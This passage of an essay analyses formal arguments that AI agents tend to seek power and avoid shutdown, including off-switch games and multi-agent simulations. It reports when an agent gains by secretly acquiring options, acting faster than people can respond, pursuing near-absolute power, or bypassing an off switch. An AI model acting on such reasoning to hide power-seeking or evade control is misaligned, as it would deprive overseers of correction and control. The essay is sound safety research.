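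The second challenge is that the threat may be easy to remove. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem, going there is the better choice for most goals. Suppose the left-hand room is closed and Dreamland has 98 states. With independent random rewards, all 98 states and the two places in the right-hand room are equally likely to be the best, so a patient agent ends up in Dreamland 98% of the time.

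Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then developers could make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland. Or defenders could reply, more plausibly, that a sophisticated agent would regard the 98 states as much the same. The number of states would then no longer measure a region's attractiveness, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number. Tarsney's permuted relations have the same weakness. Inclusion avoids it, because a position outside Dreamland includes Dreamland only if the agent can bring about every outcome available inside. An agent that could count sheep outside and also do other things would have no reason to enter.

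Thorstad's third challenge is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on shuffled versions of it. If it values shutdown most, it shuts down. The shuffled goals matter only if the agent could easily have had one of them. It is not just luck that a person would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts would mean that most shuffled versions of the person's values favor a crime, but it would not make the person more likely to commit one.

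Krakovna and Kramar partly address this by counting only goals that fit the agent's training. Which of those goals training tends to produce remains an empirical question. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and allows that their values may predictably make them unwilling to seek power. But Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about.

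### Turner's later view

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, calls both papers on power-seeking "irrelevant counting arguments" and regards thousands of hours of work on the theorems as misdirected. Turner blames the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behavior, produces systems that try to maximize reward. In modern methods, the reward controls how strongly each training example changes the network. The trained system need not try to maximize reward, so the optimal policy for a reward function may be a poor guide to what the system will do.

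Turner also quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope against predicting the results of training by counting possibilities. They point out that, of the functions that fit a network's training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, yet trained networks often do well on new data. Turner mainly criticizes the claim that language models will start scheming without being trained to pursue goals. Turner explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, and considers those more dangerous.

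Tarsney's first two propositions depend less on counting. Their central step, the menu result, holds for each goal separately, regardless of how the agent came to have it. We can apply that step to a real choice only if we know that gaining power leaves the old lotteries available.

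## Where the AI argument assumes an environment that does not react

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. This description fits a locked door but may not fit people, who can treat an agent differently once they notice its options, apparent goals or apparent policy. The fixed-environment assumption rules out all three reactions. The paper's model makes only part of this assumption, because its transitions stay the same whatever the agent's goal or policy but can depend on the agent's options, which the state can record. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the assumption that the environment does not react to the agent's policy as standard in reinforcement learning.

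Häggström (2020) says that aspects of Omohundro and Bostrom's theory need careful scrutiny once an AI has to interact with other agents. How much scrutiny they need depends on what those agents react to. A reaction to the AI's options breaks a different step of the argument than a reaction to its goals or its policy does.

### The T and B game as an MDP

Neither Turner and colleagues nor Tarsney discusses the T and B game, but we can apply their definitions to it. Suppose an AI agent takes Row's place, with Row's payoffs. It starts with only T, and can either decline B or gain it while Column watches. Column plays L if the agent lacks B and R if the agent has it. We can write these responses into the transitions, treating Column as part of the environment rather than as a player.

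| State | Act | Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without B** | T | (T, L) | 3 |
| **With B** | T | (T, R) | 0 |
| **With B** | B | (B, R) | 1 |

This is an ordinary MDP, and gaining B gives the agent two acts instead of one. But the agent can reach (T, L) only by declining B, and it can never reach (B, L), which would be worth 4. T is still available after the agent gains B, but it now leads to a different outcome. The agent therefore declines B and gets 3 instead of 1.

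The menu result and Tarsney's Proposition 1 are both still true here. Proposition 1 says that a random agent is more likely to choose a position that offers all the old lotteries and at least one more. It doesn't apply, because the position with B doesn't offer (T, L). Applying it would require the mistaken assumption that an agent with more resources can reach every outcome it could reach before.

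Assuming that the environment does not react is usually safe for a lone agent, which can leave a tool on the ground and carry on as before. It is less safe around people, even for survival. Tarsney supposes that a surviving agent could get the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing, but people may guard against an idle system that is still running and stop once it is gone. Tarsney's argument about information requires each act's lotteries after learning to average out to the lottery it had before. The earlier game in which Column learned the state violates this condition. His payoff from the general act was 2 before he learned the state and 0.8 afterward, because Row stayed out.

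Tarsney's definition of power already allows for reactions, because it concerns which outcomes an agent can bring about given everyone else's responses. In one example, friends are ordering pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Tarsney says that each of them has absolute power, "given the actual dispositions of everyone else in the room". By this definition, gaining B doesn't give the agent more power in the sense of inclusion. So if we define power as reachable outcomes when proving that it is useful, we need a further argument before we can treat it as money or computing power when predicting what AI systems will do.

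How much the agent loses also depends on whether it can undo the reaction. Suppose the game repeats, and the agent can give B up in Column's sight between rounds, after which he goes back to L. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most

(1 − γ) × (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward)

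With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent therefore risks little by gaining a resource it can give back, provided that people then treat the agent as they did before. If they never trust it again, it risks much more.

### Counting goals after the reaction

Turner and colleagues' main results require only that the new outcomes include a relabeled copy of the old ones, so (T, L) itself need not stay reachable. Swapping (T, L) with (T, R) turns the one outcome available without B into one of the two available with B, so their theorem applies to this game.

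Gaining B is best in four of the six ways to assign the payoffs 3, 1 and 0 to the three reachable outcomes, and declining it is best in the other two. The state with B also has more POWER than the state without it, 2/3 compared with 1/2, when rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. However, an agent with Row's payoffs gets 2 less if it gains B.

The count favors gaining B because Column's reaction replaces one outcome with two. Other reactions give different counts. The table assumes that no two outcomes are equally good and that every order of preference is equally likely.

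| Column's reaction if the agent gains B | Outcomes without B | Outcomes with B | Goals that favor gaining B | Goals that favor declining B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps playing L** | (T, L) | (T, L), (B, L) | 1/2 | none |
| **Switches to R** | (T, L) | (T, R), (B, R) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Shuts the agent down** | (T, L) | shutdown | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Shuts the agent down, when declining B leaves two outcomes** | (T, L), one other | shutdown | 1/3 | 2/3 |

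If Column keeps playing L after the agent gains B, gaining B is better for half of the goals and makes no difference for the other half, so declining is better for none. If he responds by shutting the agent down, gaining B is no longer better for most goals. An agent that people leave alone as long as it doesn't expand may have many outcomes available. If it had 99, and gaining B led to shutdown, gaining B would be best for only 1% of goals.

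If openly gaining resources leads to shutdown, Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown predicts that most agents maximizing their long-run average reward will avoid gaining them openly.

Real reactions are rarely this certain. Suppose Column shuts the agent down 10% of the time after the agent gains B. Gaining B then no longer lets the agent reach any single outcome with certainty, whereas declining B always leads to (T, L). Neither set of outcomes contains a relabeled copy of the other, so the theorem doesn't rank them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their similarity condition hard to satisfy, and people's responses are a likely source of such events.

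Including people's reactions in the transitions can also make an agent look more powerful than it is. If some speech would persuade Column to keep playing L, an optimal policy would use it, even if no real agent could find it. Turner and colleagues raise a similar problem with lottery tickets. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person has the power to win. They propose a version of POWER that counts only the policies an agent knows how to find. By that measure, gaining a resource could reduce an agent's power if doing so upsets people and the agent knows how to get what it wants from friendly people but not from hostile ones.

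### People who respond to goals

When Turner and colleagues apply their results to Pac-Man, they vary the player's goal but keep the rules of the game the same ("Fixing the dynamics, as the reward function varies", in their caption). This is reasonable for the ghosts, which chase the player whatever its goal. People, however, would probably give more freedom to a system that seemed to want to cure diseases than to one that seemed to want to spread them.

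The proof pairs each goal that favors the smaller menu with a goal whose rewards are swapped to favor the larger one. This works only if both menus stay the same when the goal changes. If people respond to the agent's goal, they may remove outcomes from the larger menu when the rewards are swapped.

Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or keep running, and if it keeps running it can settle in a library or a factory. With fixed transitions, running is best for four of the six possible orders of preference. Now suppose people can tell which outcome the agent most wants and shut down any agent that most wants the factory.

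| What the agent most wants | Best choice if people don't react | Best choice if people react |
|---|---|---|
| **Shutdown (2 orders)** | accept shutdown | accept shutdown |
| **Library (2 orders)** | keep running | keep running |
| **Factory (2 orders)** | keep running | no difference |

The majority of four to two becomes a tie, with two orders favoring each choice and two indifferent. People could also increase the majority by giving more options to agents whose goals they like. We can't tell from the theorem which will happen, because it holds the agent's surroundings fixed while shuffling the goals.

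A defender of the theorem could reply that people can't see an agent's goals and have to infer them from its behavior. If they rely only on what the agent has done, we can include its record in the state. People then treat agents with the same record the same way, whatever the agents' goals, so the transitions are fixed again. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the theorem harder to apply, because a relabeled copy must now match the records and people's reactions to them as well as the original outcomes. If we include people's beliefs in the state, the agent usually can't observe all of it, and Turner and colleagues leave partly observable environments to later work. The reply also doesn't cover people who learn about an agent's goals in other ways, such as by examining its internal workings or finding out how developers trained it.

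An agent whose goals others can see may also have reason to change those goals. Row benefited from a contract that fined her for playing B, and an agent could get the same benefit by coming to dislike playing B. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of an agent that adopts keeping its commitments as a final goal and lets others verify this. The agent could then make deals with partners who would otherwise not trust it. Bostrom lists this as an exception to the claim that agents will try to preserve their final goals.

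Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) take the idea further by suggesting that advanced AI systems might change their goals to get better at cooperating, bargaining, making threats and resisting blackmail. In highly competitive environments, many systems might end up with nearly the same goals, chosen for their effect on other agents. If so, the shuffled versions of a goal wouldn't be equally likely, and counting them would be a poor guide to behavior. The surviving goals could still be harmful, since a reputation for carrying out threats can also influence others.

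### People who respond to the policy

Carmakers could test a cautious driving style by having a self-driving car choose at random each day between driving carefully and driving aggressively. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues use this example to show how such a test can mislead. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day. The test therefore measures only what game theory calls the direct effect of driving carefully, and it may favor caution. Once many cautious cars are on the road, people learn that they rarely take risks and start cutting them off, which makes trips longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

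Bell and colleagues model such cases by letting the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the agent's whole policy as well as its current act. Research on performative reinforcement learning does the same. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the environment as

M(π) = (S, A, P^π, r^π, ρ, γ)

where S and A are the sets of states and actions, ρ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and γ is the discount factor. The superscripts on the transition probabilities P and the rewards r show that both can change with the policy π. The people who react need not be playing a game rationally. According to *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024), the framework is closely related to games but doesn't require the modeler to specify the other party's utility function.

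Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP can represent a predictor who forecasts the agent's act with fixed accuracy, provided that the agent can't randomize unpredictably. They consider it more realistic to assume that an AI can choose at random and that others know the probabilities, for example from reading its code.

Being predictable in this way can make extra options safer. Suppose Column can read the agent's policy and responds to that instead of to whether it has B. An agent that gains B but always plays T still gets 3. It can do better by playing T 60% of the time. Column then expects 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from L and 1 from R, so he plays L, and the agent gets

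0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4

Gaining option B hurt Row because she couldn't make Column expect her to play T. An agent whose policy Column can read is able to create that expectation, so B becomes worth having.

Many learning systems would miss this opportunity. Bell and colleagues study value-based agents, which estimate how much each act earns and learn to choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, every act it takes must be the best available given that policy. In the T and B game, B earns 1 more than T whatever policy Column has read. A value-based agent can therefore converge only to always playing B, which earns 1.

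The same problem arises in a broader class of methods. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) look for a policy that is optimal in the environment it creates. They show that repeatedly optimizing a modified objective leads to such a policy under certain assumptions about the transitions. Always playing B is stable in this sense, because Column responds with R, and B is the best reply to R. Always playing T would earn 3 but isn't stable.

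These results are about what agents learn, and they leave the goal-counting proof mostly intact. If people react to an agent's policy but not to the goal behind it, each policy still leads to one visit distribution, so the set of distributions available from a state is the same for every goal and swapping rewards works as before. Turner and colleagues don't consider this case, and the proof extends to it only if the agent compares whole policies, including ones that randomize. An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that never randomizes, but randomizing can do better when the environment reacts to the policy. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a traveler chooses between two cities while Death, who can read the traveler's policy, waits in the likelier one. If surviving is worth 10, always choosing the same city earns 0 and tossing a coin earns 5 on average.

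The AI argument is therefore most vulnerable to reactions to the agent's options, because such reactions can remove the outcomes that made a resource worth having, even when every theorem holds. Reactions to the agent's policy can make extra options more valuable, and reactions to its goals matter only if people learn those goals from something other than its record.

### Fast, hidden and dominant agents

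Defenders of the power-seeking argument can say that a fixed environment is a good approximation for the agents they worry about most. An agent that acts much faster than people might use a new resource before anyone responds. Suppose there is a probability r that Column switches to R before the agent plays B. Gaining B then gives

4(1 − r) + r = 4 − 3r

This is more than 3 if r is below 1/3, so a fast enough agent should gain B even in full view.

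Speed helps less if others can prepare in advance. If Column expects the agent to gain B too quickly for him to respond, he may play R from the start. Speed also helps only briefly if the agent still depends on others afterward. Over ten rounds, an agent that gets 4 once and 1 in each later round earns 13, while one that declines B earns 30. Ignoring reactions is justified only if a fast agent gains something in the first round that makes later reactions unimportant.

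An agent might also gain options that nobody else knows about. Neyman's theorem suggests that this can't hurt the agent, because others can't react to options they haven't noticed. If Column believes that the agent lacks B, secretly gaining B raises the agent's payoff from 3 to 4. A reactive environment can therefore change how an agent seeks power without removing its reason to seek it.

The same holds if others can't tell whether an agent has held back. If Column already assumes that the agent has B, he plays R whatever the agent does, so the agent gets 0 if it declines B and 1 if it gains it. The fixed-environment assumption can therefore also hold because everyone is suspicious. Others can discourage an agent from gaining power only if they treat it better when it holds back, which they can do only if they can tell that it has.

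The third defense, dominance, is the one Tarsney develops. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could bring about (T, L) or (B, L) whatever Column wanted, so gaining this much power rules out no outcome. No expected-utility maximizer would prefer any other position. Tarsney adds that small changes in the available lotteries change their value only slightly, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

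Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many powers, like the present human world, in which even the most powerful individuals can't get close to absolute power. Seeking power there usually brings great risks and closes off some desirable options, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney concludes that in such a world, knowing that power is useful may help relatively little in predicting what AI agents will do. The AI argument is therefore stronger if one system could pull far ahead of everyone else than if many systems and institutions keep each other in check.

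Absolute power would protect an agent from others' reactions, but they can react while it is still seeking that power. Suppose success is worth 4 to the agent, failure 0 and holding back 3. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 3/4. If holding back is worth only 1, a chance above 1/4 is enough. Tarsney likewise says that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. People can therefore discourage an attempt by making it less likely to succeed or by treating the agent well if it holds back.

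Being stronger than everyone else may not be enough for dominance. Self-Aware Systems (2009), a website about Omohundro's work, describes a "game theoretic physics" of conflict between advanced systems. Each system could make itself so complex that its competitors would waste resources trying to understand it. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, posing a hard problem is much easier than solving one, so some weaker systems might be able to coexist with stronger ones. This is only a sketch, but it gives a reason to doubt that an advantage in strength would always grow into absolute power.

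An agent can sometimes gain power without taking it from others. If friends ordering pizza would each defer to any of the others, they all have absolute power at once. This is impossible when people want different things and won't give way. Tarsney thinks power must then be at least partly rivalrous, because one person can be sure of getting their way only if the others can't prevent it. In that case, an agent seeking power would also try, to some extent, to disempower others.

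Even so, an agent that wants to keep its options open may have reasons to leave people in control of their own affairs. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues move from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at others' expense "without extended argument". Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they still lack a formal account of "if, when, or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents".

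## Models and simulations of AI power with other agents present

A 2021 project that Turner supervised was a first step toward explaining when one agent's power comes at others' expense. Other researchers, some earlier, have trained simulated agents on small grids, analyzed games in which a person can switch an AI off or predict what it will do, and tested language models. These studies differ mainly in how much the other agents can respond.

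### Power when the others' strategies stay fixed

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, measures a player's power by how well the player could do if everyone else's strategies stayed the same. Let σ stand for all the players' strategies and σ₋ᵢ for everyone's except player i's. Each player's goal is drawn at random, and i's POWER is the payoff of i's best response, averaged over the goals i might have:

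POWERᵢ(σ) = average over i's goals of maxₐ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)

In the T and B game, Row has only one goal, so her POWER is her best payoff against Column's strategy. It is 3 before she gains B, when Column plays L, and 1 in the equilibrium after she gains it. The definition therefore captures the harm from an added option, but only if we recalculate Column's strategy. If we hold his strategy fixed, adding B cannot lower her POWER.

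In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, c. Stavrianos proves that their POWERs then add up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if the players are in equilibrium.

For the proof, let Uᵢ(σ) be player i's expected payoff when everyone follows σ. A best response does at least as well as the strategy the player is using, so POWERᵢ(σ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ). Adding these inequalities gives

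Σᵢ POWERᵢ(σ) ≥ Σᵢ Uᵢ(σ) = c

The two sides are equal exactly when the players are in equilibrium, which here means that every player is already playing a best response for each possible goal.

For example, suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 if they match, and the second wins 1 if they don't, so c is 1. If both always choose heads, the first player gets 1, and the second could get 1 by switching to tails, so their POWERs add up to 2. If both toss fair coins, neither can average more than 1/2, and the total falls to 1. Any total power above c comes from the ability to exploit someone's mistake, so it disappears when nobody makes one. Turner had at first expected the total to be the same whatever the players did.

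Stavrianos suggests a more general principle of power-scarcity, on which one player's gain in power tends to be another's loss. But the theorem covers only players whose interests are completely opposed, which is rarely true of people and AI systems. For players with identical payoffs, Stavrianos suspects that total power equals the sum of the highest POWER each could have, but this can't be true of every equilibrium. In the driving game where both drivers get 2 if they keep right and 1 if they keep left, both keeping left is an equilibrium, yet it gives each driver a POWER of only 1 when each could have 2.

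### Training an AI against a frozen human

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) simulates two agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. For each of many random goals, the human agent first learns its best policy while the AI moves at random. The researchers then freeze that policy and train the AI to pursue its own goal while the human agent follows it. An agent's POWER in a state is the value it gets starting there under these policies, averaged over pairs of goals and rescaled as in the single-agent case.

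The first setting was a 3 × 3 grid. Two agents can each be in any of the nine cells, and they can share a cell, so there are 81 joint states. A goal assigns each joint state a random reward between 0 and 1.

When the two agents' goals are unrelated, the human has more POWER in the center, where more moves are available, and less when the AI is in the center. The AI also has more POWER in the center, but the human's position hardly affects the AI's POWER. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5, so states that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less, even though their goals were not chosen to conflict.

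When the goals are identical, the correlation is 1, and the human gains from the AI's options. The human's POWER is about 0.921 when the human is in a corner and the AI is in the center, and 0.914 when they swap places. The AI makes better use of the central position because it has learned to work with the human's policy, while the human learned its policy alongside a partner that moved at random.

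The researchers tested how similar the goals need to be by giving both agents the same goal with some probability and unrelated goals otherwise. The correlation between their POWER reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. This threshold depends strongly on how the goals are mixed, so we can't use it to estimate how closely a real AI's goals must match ours.

The negative correlation also depends on each agent's goals including the other's position. Neither agent can block the other on this grid, so the AI affects the human only because the human's rewards depend on where the AI is. If each agent cared only about its own position, the correlation would be exactly zero. The grid shows that unrelated goals can produce conflict, but only when each agent cares what the other does.

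The researchers froze the human's policy because a game can have several equilibria with different values, which would leave POWER undefined. Single-agent POWER uses the value of an optimal policy, but with two agents, each policy is optimal only given the other. They justify freezing the human's policy by assuming that the AI learns so much faster than the human that the policy appears fixed.

The AI therefore faces an ordinary MDP. The human agent can respond to the AI's position, but only with a policy it learned around an agent that moved randomly, and it can't change that policy when the AI becomes capable. The model thus assumes the defense from speed rather than deriving it. The human's POWER is also low partly because its policy is no longer the best one available. These experiments show what a fast optimizer could do to people who don't adapt, but they leave out the kind of reaction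 that hurt Row.

Harris and simonsdsuo then used a maze with 31 cells, which gives 961 joint states, and kept the agents' goals unrelated. They also tried a version where the agents can't share a cell. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

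The rule reduces the conflict for short-sighted agents, because both lose options when they are next to each other and so prefer to stay apart. It increases the conflict for far-sighted agents, because the AI can now trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Signs of this tactic appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

### A human who can switch the AI off

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a human and a robot both make choices. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

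Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to her and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If she knows the true value and allows only a good action, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if U is the action's value to her,

average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has negative value, because the robot learns from her decision whether the action is good. In the example, leaving her the off switch is worth 4 to the robot.

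This benefit disappears if we treat the human as part of a fixed environment, equally likely to press the switch whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then never better than the robot's best other choice. In this game, the fixed-environment assumption therefore makes the robot look more likely to resist shutdown than it would be with a human whose decision depends on whether the action is good.

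Human error also reduces the benefit of waiting. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses if she might wrongly stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring can be wrong, as when a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

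In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the AI know things that the human doesn't. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer has, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows their shared payoff from running the code, and not running it gives 0.

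| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She then learns from its waiting that the code is modern and allows it only on version 2.0, for an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an AI that shares a rational human's goal may sometimes bypass the off switch.

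The human and the AI have identical payoffs, so, as expected, better information never lowers the best payoff they can achieve together. But it can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions, the AI always defers if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the AI runs one of the two types of code without asking her. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so developers who measured only the payoff would miss the loss of control.

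In the off-switch models, giving the human information can also lower the payoff if she ignores what she could infer from the AI's decision to wait. She may use the information to stop an action that she would otherwise have rightly allowed. These models all assume that the AI wants what the human wants, so they give no reason to expect an AI with a different goal to leave the switch alone.

### Limiting what a partner could do

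A partner's options can be dangerous even when all agents share a goal, because the partner might malfunction or turn hostile. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define a partner's power over an agent as how much a change in the partner's action for one step could reduce the agent's return. They train agents to maximize their reward minus λ times this power.

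In one of their games, act X gives 3 if the partner cooperates and 0 if the partner attacks, while act Y gives 2 either way. X exposes the agent to a possible loss of 3, so X is worth 3 − 3λ. The agent prefers Y if λ is above 1/3.

They also trained pairs of agents to cook soup in a simulated kitchen. The agents can use a nearby shared pot, where a partner could add the wrong ingredient, or private pots farther away. Agents trained only for reward earned 104.9, and their partners' power over them, summed over a game, was 217 for one agent and 204 for the other. With λ at 0.25, one training method cut that power to 86 and 77, and the reward to 94.4. In a version where mixing ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000, the same method with a much smaller λ cut average power from well over 100,000 to less than 140, and again reduced the reward by about a tenth.

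When the human and the AI had identical goals on the 3 × 3 grid, the human gained from giving the AI more options. Li and Dennis show why a cautious agent might still limit a partner's options. Their measure captures the worst thing a partner could do in one step, but not how the partner would respond to being restricted.

### Predicting an AI before dealing with it

AI systems may be easier to predict than people, because others can run copies of them. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. Simulation is an extra option that provides information, and the simulated player can anticipate its use.

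Suppose Alice can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it cheats, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, she keeps her money in every equilibrium, and both gain $0.

If she can simulate the AI for 7, there is another equilibrium in which the AI cheats 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five-sixths of the time and otherwise trusts it blindly. Either choice gives her the same average:

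0.93 × 25 − 7 = 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25

The company averages 25, so both are better off, though the equilibrium in which she keeps her money still exists. More generally, when the players fail to cooperate only because the simulated player isn't trusted, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both, except in some games with ties.

Free simulation can also hurt the player who has it. In the next game, Row is the one who can simulate.

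| | Column: L | Column: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row: D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, L is better for Column whatever Row does, so he plays L, and Row plays D and gets 2. If Column expects Row to simulate him, he knows she will answer L with D and R with U, so he plays R and she gets 1. The firm that could see its rival's output had the same problem. The original equilibrium survives if simulation is free, but disappears if someone pays Row to simulate.

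The option to simulate can also leave both players worse off. Kovařík and colleagues describe two partners who could each gain 100 from a joint project. One of them would then protect their profits with a password. If the other could learn the password by simulation and steal the money, the first would refuse to start the project. In zero-sum games, by contrast, the option to simulate never hurts the player who has it, in line with the earlier guarantee.

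An AI that can randomize unpredictably weakens the case for simulation, because Alice can then learn only its probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) uses a trust game in which cooperation gives each side 20 and cheating takes 100 from Alice. Once she has paid to simulate, she will trust any AI that cooperates more than about 83% of the time (100/120), so the company has no reason to offer a more cooperative one. At that rate she only breaks even, so she can't recover the cost of simulating and walks away.

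The benefit returns if she can also choose partial trust, where each side gets 10 if the AI cooperates and she loses only 25 if it cheats. To win her full trust, the AI must now cooperate about 88% of the time. She then averages about 6, before subtracting the payoff she gives up to simulate, so both sides can gain if that amount is small.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies players who simulate their situation together, including simulations within simulations, and proves that this is equivalent to playing a game repeatedly. It predicts that joint simulation would usually help everyone, since each player would have to agree to it. But repeated games also have bad equilibria, so agreement doesn't guarantee a good result.

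### Language models as players

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested language models in games where each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. The models wrote code that analyzes the opponent's code and adapts to it. AI agents can therefore respond to each other's policies as well as to each other's past actions.

Adding a language model to a market can change the outcome even if nobody uses that model. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes a market in which Alice and Bob each choose a model to deal on their behalf. A regulator sets the market's rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages, to make the equilibrium as fair or as efficient as possible. The researchers calculated payoffs from 80,100 recorded games of bargaining, trade and persuasion among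 13 models.

In one example, Alice releases a new model, E, which both players can use.

| | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the release** | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| **After the release, new rules** | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Under the old rules, Alice would use E and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator changes the rules. Neither player uses E under the new rules, but Alice is better off than before and Bob is worse off. The researchers call this the Poisoned Apple effect. E affects the final payoffs only because the regulator reacts to how Alice would have used it.

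They repeated the calculation for 53,079 possible releases for each type of game and each regulatory aim. Among releases that helped one player and hurt the other, up to about three in ten worked this way. The effect was more common when the regulator could ban one model. In bargaining with a regulator who wants fairness, for example, its share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. The regulator might do best by banning a different model and changing the rules, so the new model could still influence the outcome without anyone using it. The share eventually fell as the regulator could ban more models.

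These figures don't estimate how often the effect occurs in real markets, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. The language models only played the recorded games. The researchers calculated how ideal players and an ideal regulator would react to a release. All the comparisons reuse the same 13 models, which date from early 2025 or before. The definition also counts payoff changes of any size. The study's contribution is to find the effect in payoffs that nobody designed to produce it.

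Real agents may not play the calculated equilibria. Goodyear and colleagues studied a road network without the extra link, where the equilibrium is an even split between routes. In an average round, only about 15% of agents took the less crowded route when they saw full transcripts, compared with about 40% when they saw summaries.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents' decisions in game-like tests may not carry over to deployment, and suggests multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor. A safety factor helps if the simulation underestimates a problem, but not if it gets the direction of an effect wrong. In the maze, the rule against sharing a cell reduced conflict between short-sighted agents but increased it between far-sighted ones, so testing with the wrong planning horizon would have led to choosing the wrong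 rule.
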